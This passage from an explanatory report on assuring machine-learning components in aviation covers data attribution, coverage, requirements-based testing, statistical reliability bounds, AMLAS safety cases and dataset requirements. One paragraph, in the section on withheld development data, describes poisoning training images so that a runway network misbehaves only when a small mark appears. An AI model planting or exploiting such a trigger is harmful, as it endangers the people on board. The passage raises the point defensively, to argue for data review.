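Aviation standards are moving towards tracing data instead. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes the draft standard ED-324 as replacing code traceability with data and model lineage, meaning records of where each dataset came from and which network trained on it. He attributes the failure of the older method partly to AI systems that can give different outputs for the same input. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can do this, but the helicopter's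 frozen network always gives the same answer for the same image. The network is hard to trace because its weights have no readable meaning.

### Data attribution

Data attribution methods connect a network's behaviour to individual training examples. They estimate how an output would change if developers removed certain examples and retrained the network.

For example, suppose the training algorithm now uses the four distances to put the threshold halfway between the farthest "warn" example and the nearest "do not warn" example, at 100 metres.

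| Example removed | New threshold |
|---|---|
| 50 metres | 100 metres |
| 80 metres | 85 metres |
| 120 metres | 140 metres |
| 200 metres | 100 metres |

The examples at 80 and 120 metres determine the behaviour, and the other two have no effect. If the component gave a false alarm at 130 metres after someone had deleted the 120-metre example, an analyst could find the cause in this table. But if the dataset contained two examples at 120 metres, removing either one alone would change nothing, so each would appear irrelevant. Analysts therefore also have to consider examples in groups.

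Nobody can retrain a large network once for every example. In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted a shortcut from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For a network with weights θ, trained on n examples, removing example z changes an output f by approximately

Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

On the right, ∇L is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest as the weights change. H measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights, and its inverse converts ∇L into an estimate of how the weights would shift if the example were removed. ∇f converts that shift into a change in the output.

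The formula works well when the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Large networks rarely satisfy those conditions. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that existing methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the results of actual retraining. Its own method calculates an example's effect through every step of a single training run with a fixed seed, and the predictions come close to the best possible. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) addresses variation between seeds, aiming to predict how the whole range of outcomes across training runs depends on the data.

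These methods can help after a failure. If the drone misses a landing, an engineer can look up the examples that made the network more likely to output "in the air" and may find a batch with wrong labels. But the engineer needs a known failure to start from, and the results cannot include examples that nobody collected. The methods also trace the network's behaviour only as far back as the data. In the table above, attribution identifies the two examples that set the threshold, but only the written requirement specifies that the threshold should be 100 metres.

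### Code coverage no longer exposes anything

In the hand-written program, a coverage report exposed the leftover branch that turned the warning off below five metres. Suppose the bench trials also left behind some training images of very close obstacles labelled "no obstacle". The network may learn the same dangerous exception, but no separate line of code implements it. The network runs every multiplication on any test image, so the coverage report shows 100%.

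Requirements coverage also fails if developers treat the trained network as the low-level requirements. Testers would have to show that their tests exercise every requirement the network expresses, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that this is impossible because nobody can list those requirements.

Like Goodloe, Kaestner doubts measures of coverage inside the network, listing several on a slide and ending by asking whether any of it makes sense. A simple formula such as price = a × rooms + b has only one path, so a single test covers it completely, even if a and b are wrong. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a later lecture from the same course, Machine Learning in Production, adds that tests written to raise such measures often use artificial inputs that would never occur in reality. Searching directly for inputs that break a stated rule is usually more efficient.

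A more promising answer is to measure how much of the world outside the program the data covers. Cofer asks whether engineers could move from "pixel space" to "scenario space". They would describe scenes in a scripting language, generate images of them, and count the kinds of scene the dataset includes. Aravantinos and Diehl's domain coverage model would allow a similar count for real images.

Scenario coverage still lacks the independence of code coverage, which compares the program with tests that people wrote separately from it. The developers' list of scenarios guides both data collection and the coverage measurement. If nobody thought of wet grass, the dataset contains none, and the coverage report doesn't show the gap.

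### Is the trained model the specification?

Some of these difficulties disappear if the data is not the specification. In a 2020 blog post, *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering*, Kaestner argued that the trained model itself is the specification, a view he calls his pet theory.

In Kaestner's version of the comparison, gathering data is like interviewing the future users of a system. In both cases, an engineer asks whether there is enough material and whether it represents everyone. The users' goals conflict, so somebody has to find a compromise. The learned model is the result, and producing a program from it is trivial. His example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a person will be arrested again, one of which predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. People can object that this is a bad rule even if a program follows it perfectly.

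Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. In Kaestner's view, a learned component is easy to verify, and nearly all the difficulty lies in validation. In student seminar slides on the same idea, *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020) conclude that a correct implementation with a wrong result may have the wrong model.

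The component that warns below 85 metres has no fault if the four examples are the requirements, because it meets them all. If the component is the specification, a reviewer who compares its 85 metres with the 100 metres in the high-level requirement will reject it. Kaestner's view also explains why developers tolerate some wrong predictions in a useful model, and why the same data can lead to several models, just as two analysts can write different specifications after the same interviews.

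The comparison requires a specification that the reviewer can read. A threshold or a list of rules is readable, but millions of weights are not, and Kaestner himself asks what to do when nobody can understand the model. Dmitriev and colleagues made essentially the same comparison when they treated the trained network as low-level requirements. They found that human reviewers could not check it for accuracy, consistency or traceability, and proposed that tests could supply some of the missing evidence. Kaestner also expects his comparison to confuse most people without a longer explanation.

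Calling an image-reading network the specification correctly identifies what needs approval, but gives a reviewer no new way to approve it. The training data is still useful, much as interview notes are when reviewing software requirements. A reviewer can use it to discover that the developers included no images of wet grass, but not to confirm that the model learned the right thing from the images they did include.

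### Bringing back written requirements

On either view, engineers still need statements that people can read. Nobody can fully specify what a power line looks like, but engineers can specify parts of the network's behaviour and test those.

One kind of partial specification is an invariant, a relationship that should hold between outputs even when nobody knows the right output. Machine Learning in Production gives the general form

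f(g(x)) = h(f(x)) for every input x

Here f is the network, g is a change to the input, and h is the change that should follow in the output. If g mirrors the helicopter's camera image from left to right, h should leave the output unchanged, since a wire on the left is as dangerous as a wire on the right. Testers can check this on any number of unlabelled images. But a network that never warned would also pass, so an invariant can support only part of the assurance case.

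For small networks, a tool can sometimes check a written rule for every input in a range, including those between examples. Cofer describes such an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from one approaching head-on at the minimum distance. These rules were easy to express because the network's inputs were quantities such as distance and direction, whereas no equivalent formula exists for "a wire is visible in the image".

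*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test written rules about images. Each rule has the form "if this is in the scene, then the component shall do that". Under one rule, based on Virginia traffic law, the component shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. This rule is deliberately weaker than the law, which already forbids following at somewhat longer distances, so any violation of the rule also violates the law.

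The method has four steps:

1. The developers label the training images with a fixed vocabulary, including phrases such as "in the same lane". Software can do most of this.
2. They select the training images that satisfy the "if" part of a rule.
3. They use those images to adjust an existing image generator, Flux, so that it produces new images of the same situation.
4. They run the component on the new images and check whether each output obeys the "then" part.

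The researchers wrote 23 rules for four sets of images: handwritten digits, faces, simulated driving and ImageNet. For the first three sets, which had 19 of the rules, 91.9% of the generated images satisfied the "if" part, according to automatic classifiers. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 rules. A digit classifier with 99.49% accuracy on its ordinary test set failed on more than a tenth of the generated images of very thickly drawn sevens.

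The driving rules were the most instructive.

| If... | the component shall... | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| the car is in the rightmost lane and not in an intersection | not steer right | Almost no failures |
| a red or yellow light controls the lane | decelerate | Very many failures, often with a light far down the road |
| the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the lane | accelerate | Roughly one failure in nine tests, but the images were at fault |

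The failures at red lights revealed a gap in the rule more than a fault in the component, since a driver need not brake for a light several hundred metres away. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance to the rule, such as "within 25 metres". Engineers often correct requirements after testing ordinary software too, and the correction was possible here because the rule was written down.

The failures at green lights did not count against the component. The researchers examined 30 of them, and every image contained a vehicle within 10 metres, so the rule did not apply. After they changed the images used to adjust the generator, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that image did not satisfy the rule's conditions either. They report false positive rates below 11.5% across the study, but they calculate the rate as a share of all tests, not of the failures. For the original green-light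 rule it was 11.3%, even though every failure they examined was false. A developer who used the method would still need people to look at the failing images.

Other researchers are trying to write better requirements before training begins. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues set out what experts know about causes and effects, then derive written requirements for the data and the model from it. Their example is an industrial fault detector. In August 2026, *From Failure to Alignment* still described a systematic process for machine learning requirements as something the field needs.

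Mozumder and colleagues argue that although a driving network will have trained on many scenes relevant to the law on following distance, this alone is no evidence that it will obey the law in a scene it was not trained on. Their tests provide some of that evidence, but the tests also depend on the training data. The generator learns each situation from the training images, and the researchers judge its output to be realistic and varied by comparing it with those same images. If none of the training images contains snow, the generated tests are unlikely to contain any.

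## If the finished network can be tested, why examine its training data?

An engineer could reasonably propose to test the finished network thoroughly and ignore where it came from. The helicopter carries the network's frozen weights and a short program that runs them, but not the training images. The pilot needs the network to detect wires reliably, regardless of which photographs the developers used or how good they were.

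### The case for testing alone

Test results are product evidence, because they come from examining the finished component. A review of the development data is process evidence, because it concerns how the component was made. DO-178C relies heavily on process evidence, but its reviewers can read each document in the chain from requirement to code. For a neural network, process evidence reveals less about the product. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same photographs, and a reviewer who approved those photographs would still not have known which network classified pixelated images most accurately.

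Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, a set of FAA slides, gives the principle behind this view. A component's requirements come from the system around it, whatever technique the developer chooses, so its verification should not depend on the technique either. A regulator could then set the same tests for a hand-written obstacle detector and a neural network.

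The FAA has raised a similar concern about the draft aviation standard ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency thinks the draft emphasizes development processes when it should emphasize evaluating the deployed network. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained network. It expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them.

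| Characteristic | Meaning | For the helicopter, an engineer might check |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | How often the network gives the answer on the label |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What the lamp does in daylight, and what it does after dark |
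| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the network makes predictions | How often it misses wires on new flights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | How far the measured miss rate could be from the true one |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes a little | Whether the lamp goes out if the image is slightly darker |
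| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data covers the whole domain of valid inputs | Whether the images include every kind of permitted weather |

Data completeness is a property of the dataset rather than the network, and measuring precision requires the expected outputs in the modelling data. The FAA therefore wants to see data even while it asks for more attention to the finished product. Pham does too. The same slides describe complete data as important for a model's reliability and warn that collecting too many examples from one part of the domain will shift the model. The main reason to want more than test results is that they can support only modest claims.

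### How many tests without a failure?

A network that fails each trial with probability p has a 1 − p chance of passing one trial and a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent trials. If (1 − p)ⁿ is very small and the network under test passes all n trials anyway, either the testers were lucky or its true failure probability is lower than p.

The testers decide beforehand how much luck they will tolerate. If they call this α, they can claim a failure probability of at most p, with confidence 1 − α, when

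(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the testers need about 3/p trials. For p = 0.001, the exact number of trials is 2,995. If p is one in a billion, they need about 3 billion.

The usual limits for aircraft failures are probabilities per flight hour. If each failure-free hour counts as one trial, the bound gives these figures:

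| Failure category | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One aircraft flying without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A manufacturer could fly 3,000 hours, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to reach 3 billion. These figures also assume no failures. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for p = 0.001 from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the developers retrain the network to correct the failure, its weights change and the count starts again from zero.

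The difficulty is much older than neural networks on aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that statistical testing of such software takes an exorbitant amount of time. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers begin with almost no information about a program, and it then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is roughly

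t / (t + s)

After 10,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99.9% chance of running for another 10 hours without failing, but only an even chance of running for another 10,000. To claim more, engineers must have had good reasons to trust the program before the test began. Knowing how it was developed could be one such reason, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this could justify claiming a rate anywhere near one failure in a billion hours. The same doubt applies to training data. A reviewer who finds a dataset excellent has learned something useful, but has no accepted way to convert that finding into a number of flight hours.

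### Trials drawn as in use

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and the testers draw them in the same way as real operation will. A frozen network always gives the same answer for the same image, so the chance in "failure probability" comes entirely from which images it meets. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the probability as a sum over every possible input x:

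P(failure) = Σ Pr(x) · 1(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and 1(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

The failure rate can therefore change while the network stays the same. Suppose the helicopter's network gets 10% of images wrong when the sun is low and 0.01% wrong otherwise. The failure rate is about 0.11% for an operator who meets low sun in 1% of images, and about 3% for one who flies evening patrols and meets it in 30%. Testers who flew only around noon would have measured 0.01%.

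Independence is just as easy to lose. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, gives the example of a system that uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. A missing warning is a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking for signs. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most two out of 10,000 taxi operations.

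Pai converts this limit into one for a single image. Let m be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. The system misses the sign altogether if seven or more of the 12 images are misses, which for independent images has the probability

P(missed sign) = Σ (12 choose i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

The result reaches two in 10,000 when m is about 0.124, so Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The strict limit per taxi operation therefore still allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten.

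However, consecutive video frames are not independent, because mud that covers half a sign in one frame also covers it in the next. In the extreme case, all 12 images of a sign succeed or fail together, and a network that misses 10% of images also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai recognises that the frames are correlated and assumes independence only to set the requirement, which testers must then verify with realistic sequences. Even if the network misses no signs, that takes about 15,000 separate encounters with signs, which is far more work than collecting 15,000 frames. Pai also calculates, using a pessimistic formula, that 26,393 independent images are needed for a 99.9% probability that the measured miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. Both of these sample sizes are for a minor failure.

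A failure rate per image also differs from a failure rate per flight hour. If the helicopter's camera supplies an image every 50 milliseconds, the network processes 72,000 images an hour. The 2,995 images that support a failure probability of 0.001 would cover two and a half minutes of flight, and a network that failed at that rate would get 72 images wrong every hour. Whether the pilot noticed these errors would depend on how the rest of the system combined the images.

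At 1,000 images a second, a computer could process 3 billion images in 35 days. But somebody would have to obtain that many independent images, in the proportions found in real flights, each labeled with the correct answer. A simulator can produce them, but then the claim is only as reliable as the simulator. So an engineer who tests only the finished network still has to review one dataset, the qualification data. Justifying a review of the development data as well requires a separate argument.

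### Data that makes success possible

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is used to build a safety case for a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers finish each stage by writing its part of the argument.

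In the data stage, the developers argue that the data used to develop and verify the network is sufficient. They have to support two claims:

- The data requirements are good enough to make it possible to develop a network that meets its safety requirements.
- The datasets meet those data requirements, which cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

According to AMLAS, data alone cannot guarantee that the network will meet its safety requirements. Developers have little reason to expect reliable detection in fog if the development data contains no fog. Including plenty of foggy examples removes one cause of failure, but training may still go wrong.

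Verification, mostly by testing, provides the evidence that the network meets its requirements. The data argument adds confidence to that result because tests leave some doubt, and they leave more when the permitted failure rate is lower. If tests could settle the matter, the data claim would be redundant, because a network that meets its requirements proves that such a network is possible.

Developers who use AMLAS train and tune networks on one dataset and compare candidates on a second, the internal test data. They test a network on a third, the verification data, only once they consider the network fit for release. The verification data corresponds to qualification data. People independent of the developers must collect and manage it, because developers who knew its contents could fix the particular failures it reveals without fixing the weakness that caused them.

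Paterson and colleagues want those people to look for faults. In their example of a car that must recognise stop signs, the verification images include unusually many difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. This is a good way to find faults, but it breaks the condition that testers draw trials in the proportions found in real use. Testers who know how common each condition is can correct the estimate by weighting the results. If one image in 1,000 in real use shows a partly hidden sign in fog, they give the failure rate for such images a weight of one thousandth. Otherwise, they need a second, representative set to estimate a failure rate.

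In the stop-sign example, the developers count the images in their development data by weather, find too few with heavy rain, and add synthetic ones. Verification might have exposed the same weakness later, but only if the people who collected the verification data had thought to include heavy rain.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

Engineers at GE have built a different argument on the Overarching Properties, three general properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software that existing guidance does not suit. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, set out the definitions. Slightly simplified, they are:

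- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want. That includes whatever the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the record requires under foreseeable operating conditions, both normal and abnormal.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that would compromise the safety assessment.

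The hand-written helicopter program can fail in each of these ways. If 100 metres is too short a warning distance, that is a failure of Intent. If the programmer types "or" instead of "and", that is a failure of Correctness. The leftover branch that turns off the warning below five metres is a failure of Innocuity.

The working group that wrote the properties also tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has them. It dropped its plan to publish the criteria after case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in the approach. An applicant must therefore construct an argument for each property and find evidence for every premise.

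Paul, Prince and colleagues first tried this on networks that monitor a backup battery, where the worst failure was minor (*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, 2023). In July 2026 the GE engineers published a much harder case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a hypothetical system that lines up an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. A network uses a camera image to calculate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A flight management system uses these figures to steer. A failure could be catastrophic, so the researchers assume level A.

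They place the development data under Intent for a reason close to Banks and Ashmore's. They regard a network's low-level requirements as analogous to what the algorithm learned from the training data. The Intent argument therefore has to show that the development data suits the foreseeable operating conditions and contains no malicious or incorrect examples, such as an image labeled with the wrong angle, which would in effect be a wrong requirement.

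The qualification data belongs under Correctness, where the engineers have to show that the training process was suitable, that the qualification data meets the conditions set for it, and that the network satisfies its requirements when they test it on that data.

The development and qualification datasets must be logically independent, and neither team may use the other's. As in AMLAS, this keeps the developers from fitting the network to the qualification images. It also keeps the people who decide whether the network passes from seeing the development data, which could bias them. The datasets will still resemble each other statistically, since both have to represent the same operating conditions. Paul and colleagues concede that the separation would not matter if the qualification data captured those conditions completely. For a camera on a runway, the data can only be a sample of those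 conditions.

### A requirement for the training images

Paul and colleagues examined how the network could contribute to a dangerous steering error. In a robustness failure, for example, noise, tilt or stretching slightly distorts an image, and the network calculates a wrong correction because its training data contained nothing similar. To prevent this, they wrote a low-level requirement that the training data include augmented images. These must cover all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output under foreseeable operating conditions.

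The only low-level requirement that Paul and colleagues list for the network governs its data. A reviewer could not verify this requirement as written, because it refers to "all known" variations without a list of those the developers knew about. They call the requirement notional and leave its quality outside their scope. Their high-level requirement is for the network to compute the angle to the centreline, but it gives no permitted error, so a tester would not know which results to reject.

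The report includes test results for several small networks, which other researchers had trained on simulated images of one runway. These results can be used to compare what a tester and a data reviewer would discover. One network was trained only on morning images, and another on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images. The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Tested on | Trained on morning images | Trained on all four conditions |
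|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Night | 103.4 | 15.7 |

The two networks perform almost equally well across the three daytime conditions, averaging 3.3 and 3.2, so a tester with no night images would have little reason to prefer either. A reviewer of the morning network's training set would immediately see that it contained no night images. But a tester who had night images would discover the fault without seeing the training data. The tester would also find, as a reviewer could not, that the network trained on all four conditions still has four to six times as much error at night as by day, even though its training set included about 45,000 night images.

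Night is an obvious condition to test, so a data review is more valuable for finding gaps that the tests share. The design has cameras on the nose and both wings, but this dataset's images come only from a simulated camera on the right wing. The dataset's creators split these images into training, validation and test sets, so the test images have the same viewpoint. A network could score perfectly on them, and the tester still wouldn't know how it would perform on images from the nose camera.

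### Why three channels?

Even with good data, Paul and colleagues cannot rule out that the network will give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has not processed before. The network has no information beyond what it learned from the development data, so it cannot detect the mistake. No requirement on the network would prevent every such error. A direct argument for Innocuity would also require traceability, which neural networks lack.

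Paul and colleagues therefore take a more cautious approach to Innocuity. They list the ways in which the component could fail and require a mitigation for each, either in the component or in the equipment that receives its output. The runway system has three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system compares their results and must announce a failure if all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. The researchers offer this as a simple example of a mitigation and acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failures is complete.

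The benefit of the extra channels depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each network is wrong for one image in 1,000. If the errors are independent, at least two networks are wrong at once about three times in a million, and all three about once in a billion. But if the three run the same weights, or were trained on the same images, an unusual patch of fresh white paint may mislead all of them. In the worst case, all three are wrong together once in 1,000 images, and if they agree on the same wrong position, the flight management system will detect no disagreement to report.

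Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant software in 1993. Engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, but no feasible experiment can confirm this at very low failure rates. For the runway system, a reviewer can at least use the development data to find out whether the three networks learned from the same images and which conditions are missing from the data for all three.

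### If nobody saw the development data

Suppose a supplier delivers the runway system but refuses to release the development data. The regulator has its own qualification images and can run as many tests as it likes.

| Conclusion | Without the development data |
|---|---|
| The network was accurate on the qualification images | Stands |
| Its failure rate in use is below a modest limit, such as one in 1,000 | Stands, if the images are independent and representative and the supplier never had them |
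| The development data contained no wrong or malicious examples | Falls |
| The component rejects images unlike those it was trained on | Falls |
| The three networks do not share gaps in their training | Falls |
| The system has the property of Intent, as Paul and colleagues argue it | Falls |
| Its failure rate is below one in a billion | Had no adequate support from tests or data in the first place |

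The regulator can protect the claim about a modest failure rate by collecting its test images after the supplier has frozen the weights. It then knows that the development data doesn't include them, even without access to that data.

Malicious training examples are harder to catch by testing. An attacker could add images that show a small mark beside the runway and are labelled with the wrong angle. The network might then work normally until the mark appears in an image, and the regulator's test images are unlikely to contain it. A reviewer with access to the development data has a chance of finding the altered images.

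The conclusion about rejecting unfamiliar images concerns the input filter in each channel, which is meant to block images that fall outside what the network learned from. Without the development data, the regulator has nothing to compare the blocked images with. Even with the data, how to define "outside" for inputs as complex as images is an open question, according to Paul and colleagues. They also leave open how to test efficiently whether a dataset is representative.

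An AMLAS safety case would lose less, because it would still include the claim that the network passed its tests. But there would be weaker grounds for believing that the network will do as well on other images. Where a failure would be minor, the regulator might compensate by requiring a few thousand more hours of testing, but that is not an option where a failure would be catastrophic.

Examining the data can also weaken a conclusion. Daw and Holloway recount that in GE's earlier work on the backup battery, the engineers established Innocuity for the network that estimates the battery's health, but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because the data was not representative enough.

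## How is a dataset checked against its requirements?

GE's engineers judged that their battery data was not representative enough. A reviewer can reach such a judgement only by comparing the data with a statement of what it should contain. Developers who use AMLAS, the York method for building safety cases, write that statement as a set of data requirements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a procedure with five main steps:

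1. Derive data requirements from the component's own requirements and its operational design domain.
2. Justify them in a report, by explaining why data that meets them would make it possible to train a satisfactory network.
3. Collect and label the data, and log the decisions made along the way.
4. Check the development, internal test and verification datasets against the data requirements.
5. Record every discrepancy, and correct or justify it.

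Many different datasets could meet the same requirements, so a reviewer needs the log to understand how the developers arrived at this one.

### From the component's requirements to the data

Paterson and colleagues derive a data requirement for their stop-sign detector from its safety requirement, which is to detect a stop sign in the correct place in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres. Engineers usually score such detectors by mean average precision, which combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The developers therefore require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and the network must keep that score across listed amounts of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This means the dataset must contain every viable combination of these conditions.

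Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other factors have three, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations before anyone removes the impossible ones. The list of factors leaves out distance, so a dataset could contain all 1,728 combinations with every sign 10 metres away. A score of 0.90 does not by itself mean that the network finds 95% of signs within 80 metres. The developers would have to calculate distances from their images to connect the two figures.

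Picard and colleagues search for factors more systematically. The written requirement for their railway signal recogniser includes working day and night, which they turn into a range of light levels. Most factors are not in any written requirement. Train drivers know from experience that speed and changes of contrast affect how well they can read a signal, so both go on the list, even if they affect a network less. Other factors, such as temperature, may affect a network but not a driver. To find these, the engineers follow the light from the signal to the camera's sensor and ask what could alter the image on the way. For example, a banked track tilts the signal in the image, and vibration shakes the camera.

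Picard and colleagues want three experts to share this work, one each in the railway, the recording equipment and machine learning. Even these experts may not know which factors matter until there is a network to test, so the researchers suggest refining the data requirements alongside the network.

### Four types of data requirement

Suppose an aircraft has a camera that must recognise six types of airport sign during taxiing. AMLAS calls for four types of data requirement, and developers can write each type well or badly.

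| Type | What it specifies | Badly written | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended conditions of use | Images shall be sufficiently representative of the aircraft's camera. | Every image shall come from the aircraft's model of camera, mounted 2.5 to 3.5 metres above the ground. |
| Completeness | Which measurable conditions the data must cover | Images shall cover all weather. | For each listed combination of weather, time of day, surface and sign type, there shall be images from at least three airports. |
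| Accuracy | How correct the measurements and labels must be | Each box shall contain the whole sign. | Each box shall contain the whole sign and be at most 10% wider or taller than the smallest box that does. |
| Balance | How the examples must be distributed | No sign type shall be under-represented. | Each sign type shall make up 12% to 20% of the labelled signs. |

The phrase "sufficiently representative" comes from the stop-sign example, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a given camera is sufficiently representative. The badly written accuracy requirement also resembles one from that example. A box drawn around the entire image would satisfy it, which is a harder fault to notice. The 10% limit, which Hawkins and colleagues use in a requirement for a pedestrian detector's output, rules out such a box.

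A reviewer can check a dataset against the better versions of these requirements, but the requirements themselves could still be wrong. Counting the airports in a dataset is much easier than explaining why three are enough. Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review and statistical analysis for the justification report, but give no formula. They illustrate the effect of a missing requirement with a model that DeepMind trained to detect acute kidney failure. In its training data, 93.6% of the patients were male, though doctors would use the model for both sexes. A requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed the problem.

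### Balanced or representative?

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the same four properties and adds representativeness. A representative dataset reflects the characteristics of the population it comes from, in the right proportions, so it cannot also be balanced if some classes are rare. If 1% of the signs an aircraft passes are "No Entry" signs, a dataset with equal numbers of all six sign types is biased by definition. Agogino and colleagues consider this bias desirable for classification, because a network trained on the true proportions may keep choosing the common classes when the right answer is a rare one. Picard and colleagues instead want classes to appear in the same proportions as in operation, and require developers to justify any difference.

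The choice changes what the network's output means. Suppose half of the training images contain a "No Entry" sign, but only one image in 100 does in use. If the images within each class are otherwise alike in training and in use, then

true odds = reported odds × (0.01 / 0.99) ÷ (0.5 / 0.5)

When the network outputs a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. The formula corrects them to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. An engineer who sets the warning threshold by weighing missed signs against false alarms has to use the corrected probability.

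The same word can also mean different things. To Picard and colleagues, a dataset is valid if every pair of input and label complies with the specification, which would mostly fall under accuracy in AMLAS. To Agogino and colleagues, a valid dataset is representative and relevant, which requires it to be accurate and complete. A developer who reports that the data is "valid" could therefore mean that the labels are right or that the whole dataset is fit for use.

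Picard and colleagues also require completeness and innocuity. A complete dataset represents all foreseeable conditions. Innocuity, which has no direct counterpart among AMLAS's four types, means that the dataset specifies nothing beyond the intended function, or that the developers have shown any extra function to be harmless. If every photograph of a "No Entry" sign also contained an orange barrier, the examples would teach the network to report "No Entry" when it detects a barrier, even though all the labels were correct. Engineers could look for such associations by having a simple program predict the sign type from other recorded facts, such as the airport or the presence of a barrier. If its predictions are much better than chance, someone has to find out why. This method cannot reveal an association with something that nobody recorded.

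### Planning the checks before collecting anything

Picard and colleagues want a verification plan before the dataset exists, because some checks need information that the network never uses. For instance, a program needs the time and the camera's position to calculate the sun's elevation in an image. The plan contains a procedure for each requirement. For a manual check, it also specifies how to choose the sample, what skills the inspectors need and how they decide whether the data passes. Picard and colleagues prefer automatic checks where possible, since a program can examine every image and repeat the work whenever the dataset changes.

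For the airport signs, the work might divide like this:

| Check | A program can... | A person has to... |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | compare the recorded camera model and height with the permitted ones | decide whether a different camera is similar enough |
| Completeness | count the images for each combination of conditions | choose the conditions and rule out impossible combinations |
| Accuracy | find missing labels and boxes that extend outside the image | inspect a sample and settle disagreements |
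| Balance | compare the proportions with the specified ones | choose the proportions |
| Separation of the datasets | find identical or nearly identical images | decide whether another day or another airport is separate enough |
| Synthetic images | compare their brightness and contrast with real images | judge whether the remaining differences matter |

While collecting and labelling the data, developers make choices that a reviewer could not guess from the files. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a team that films from an experimental version of a vehicle and assumes that its different handling does not affect the video. In medical records, reported rates of missing data range from 30% to 80%, and developers might fill in a missing blood pressure from the patient's age. The log should give the reasons for these choices. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest having at least three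 people agree on each label, or asking an expert to check a random sample.

### Dividing up the domain

A label gives the right answer for an image but not the reason the image is in the dataset. Aravantinos and Diehl proposed a domain coverage model that gives this reason by linking each image to one part of the surroundings, and each part to a high-level requirement. A reviewer can then trace a requirement, such as recognising signs at night, to the images included for it, or trace an image back to its requirement.

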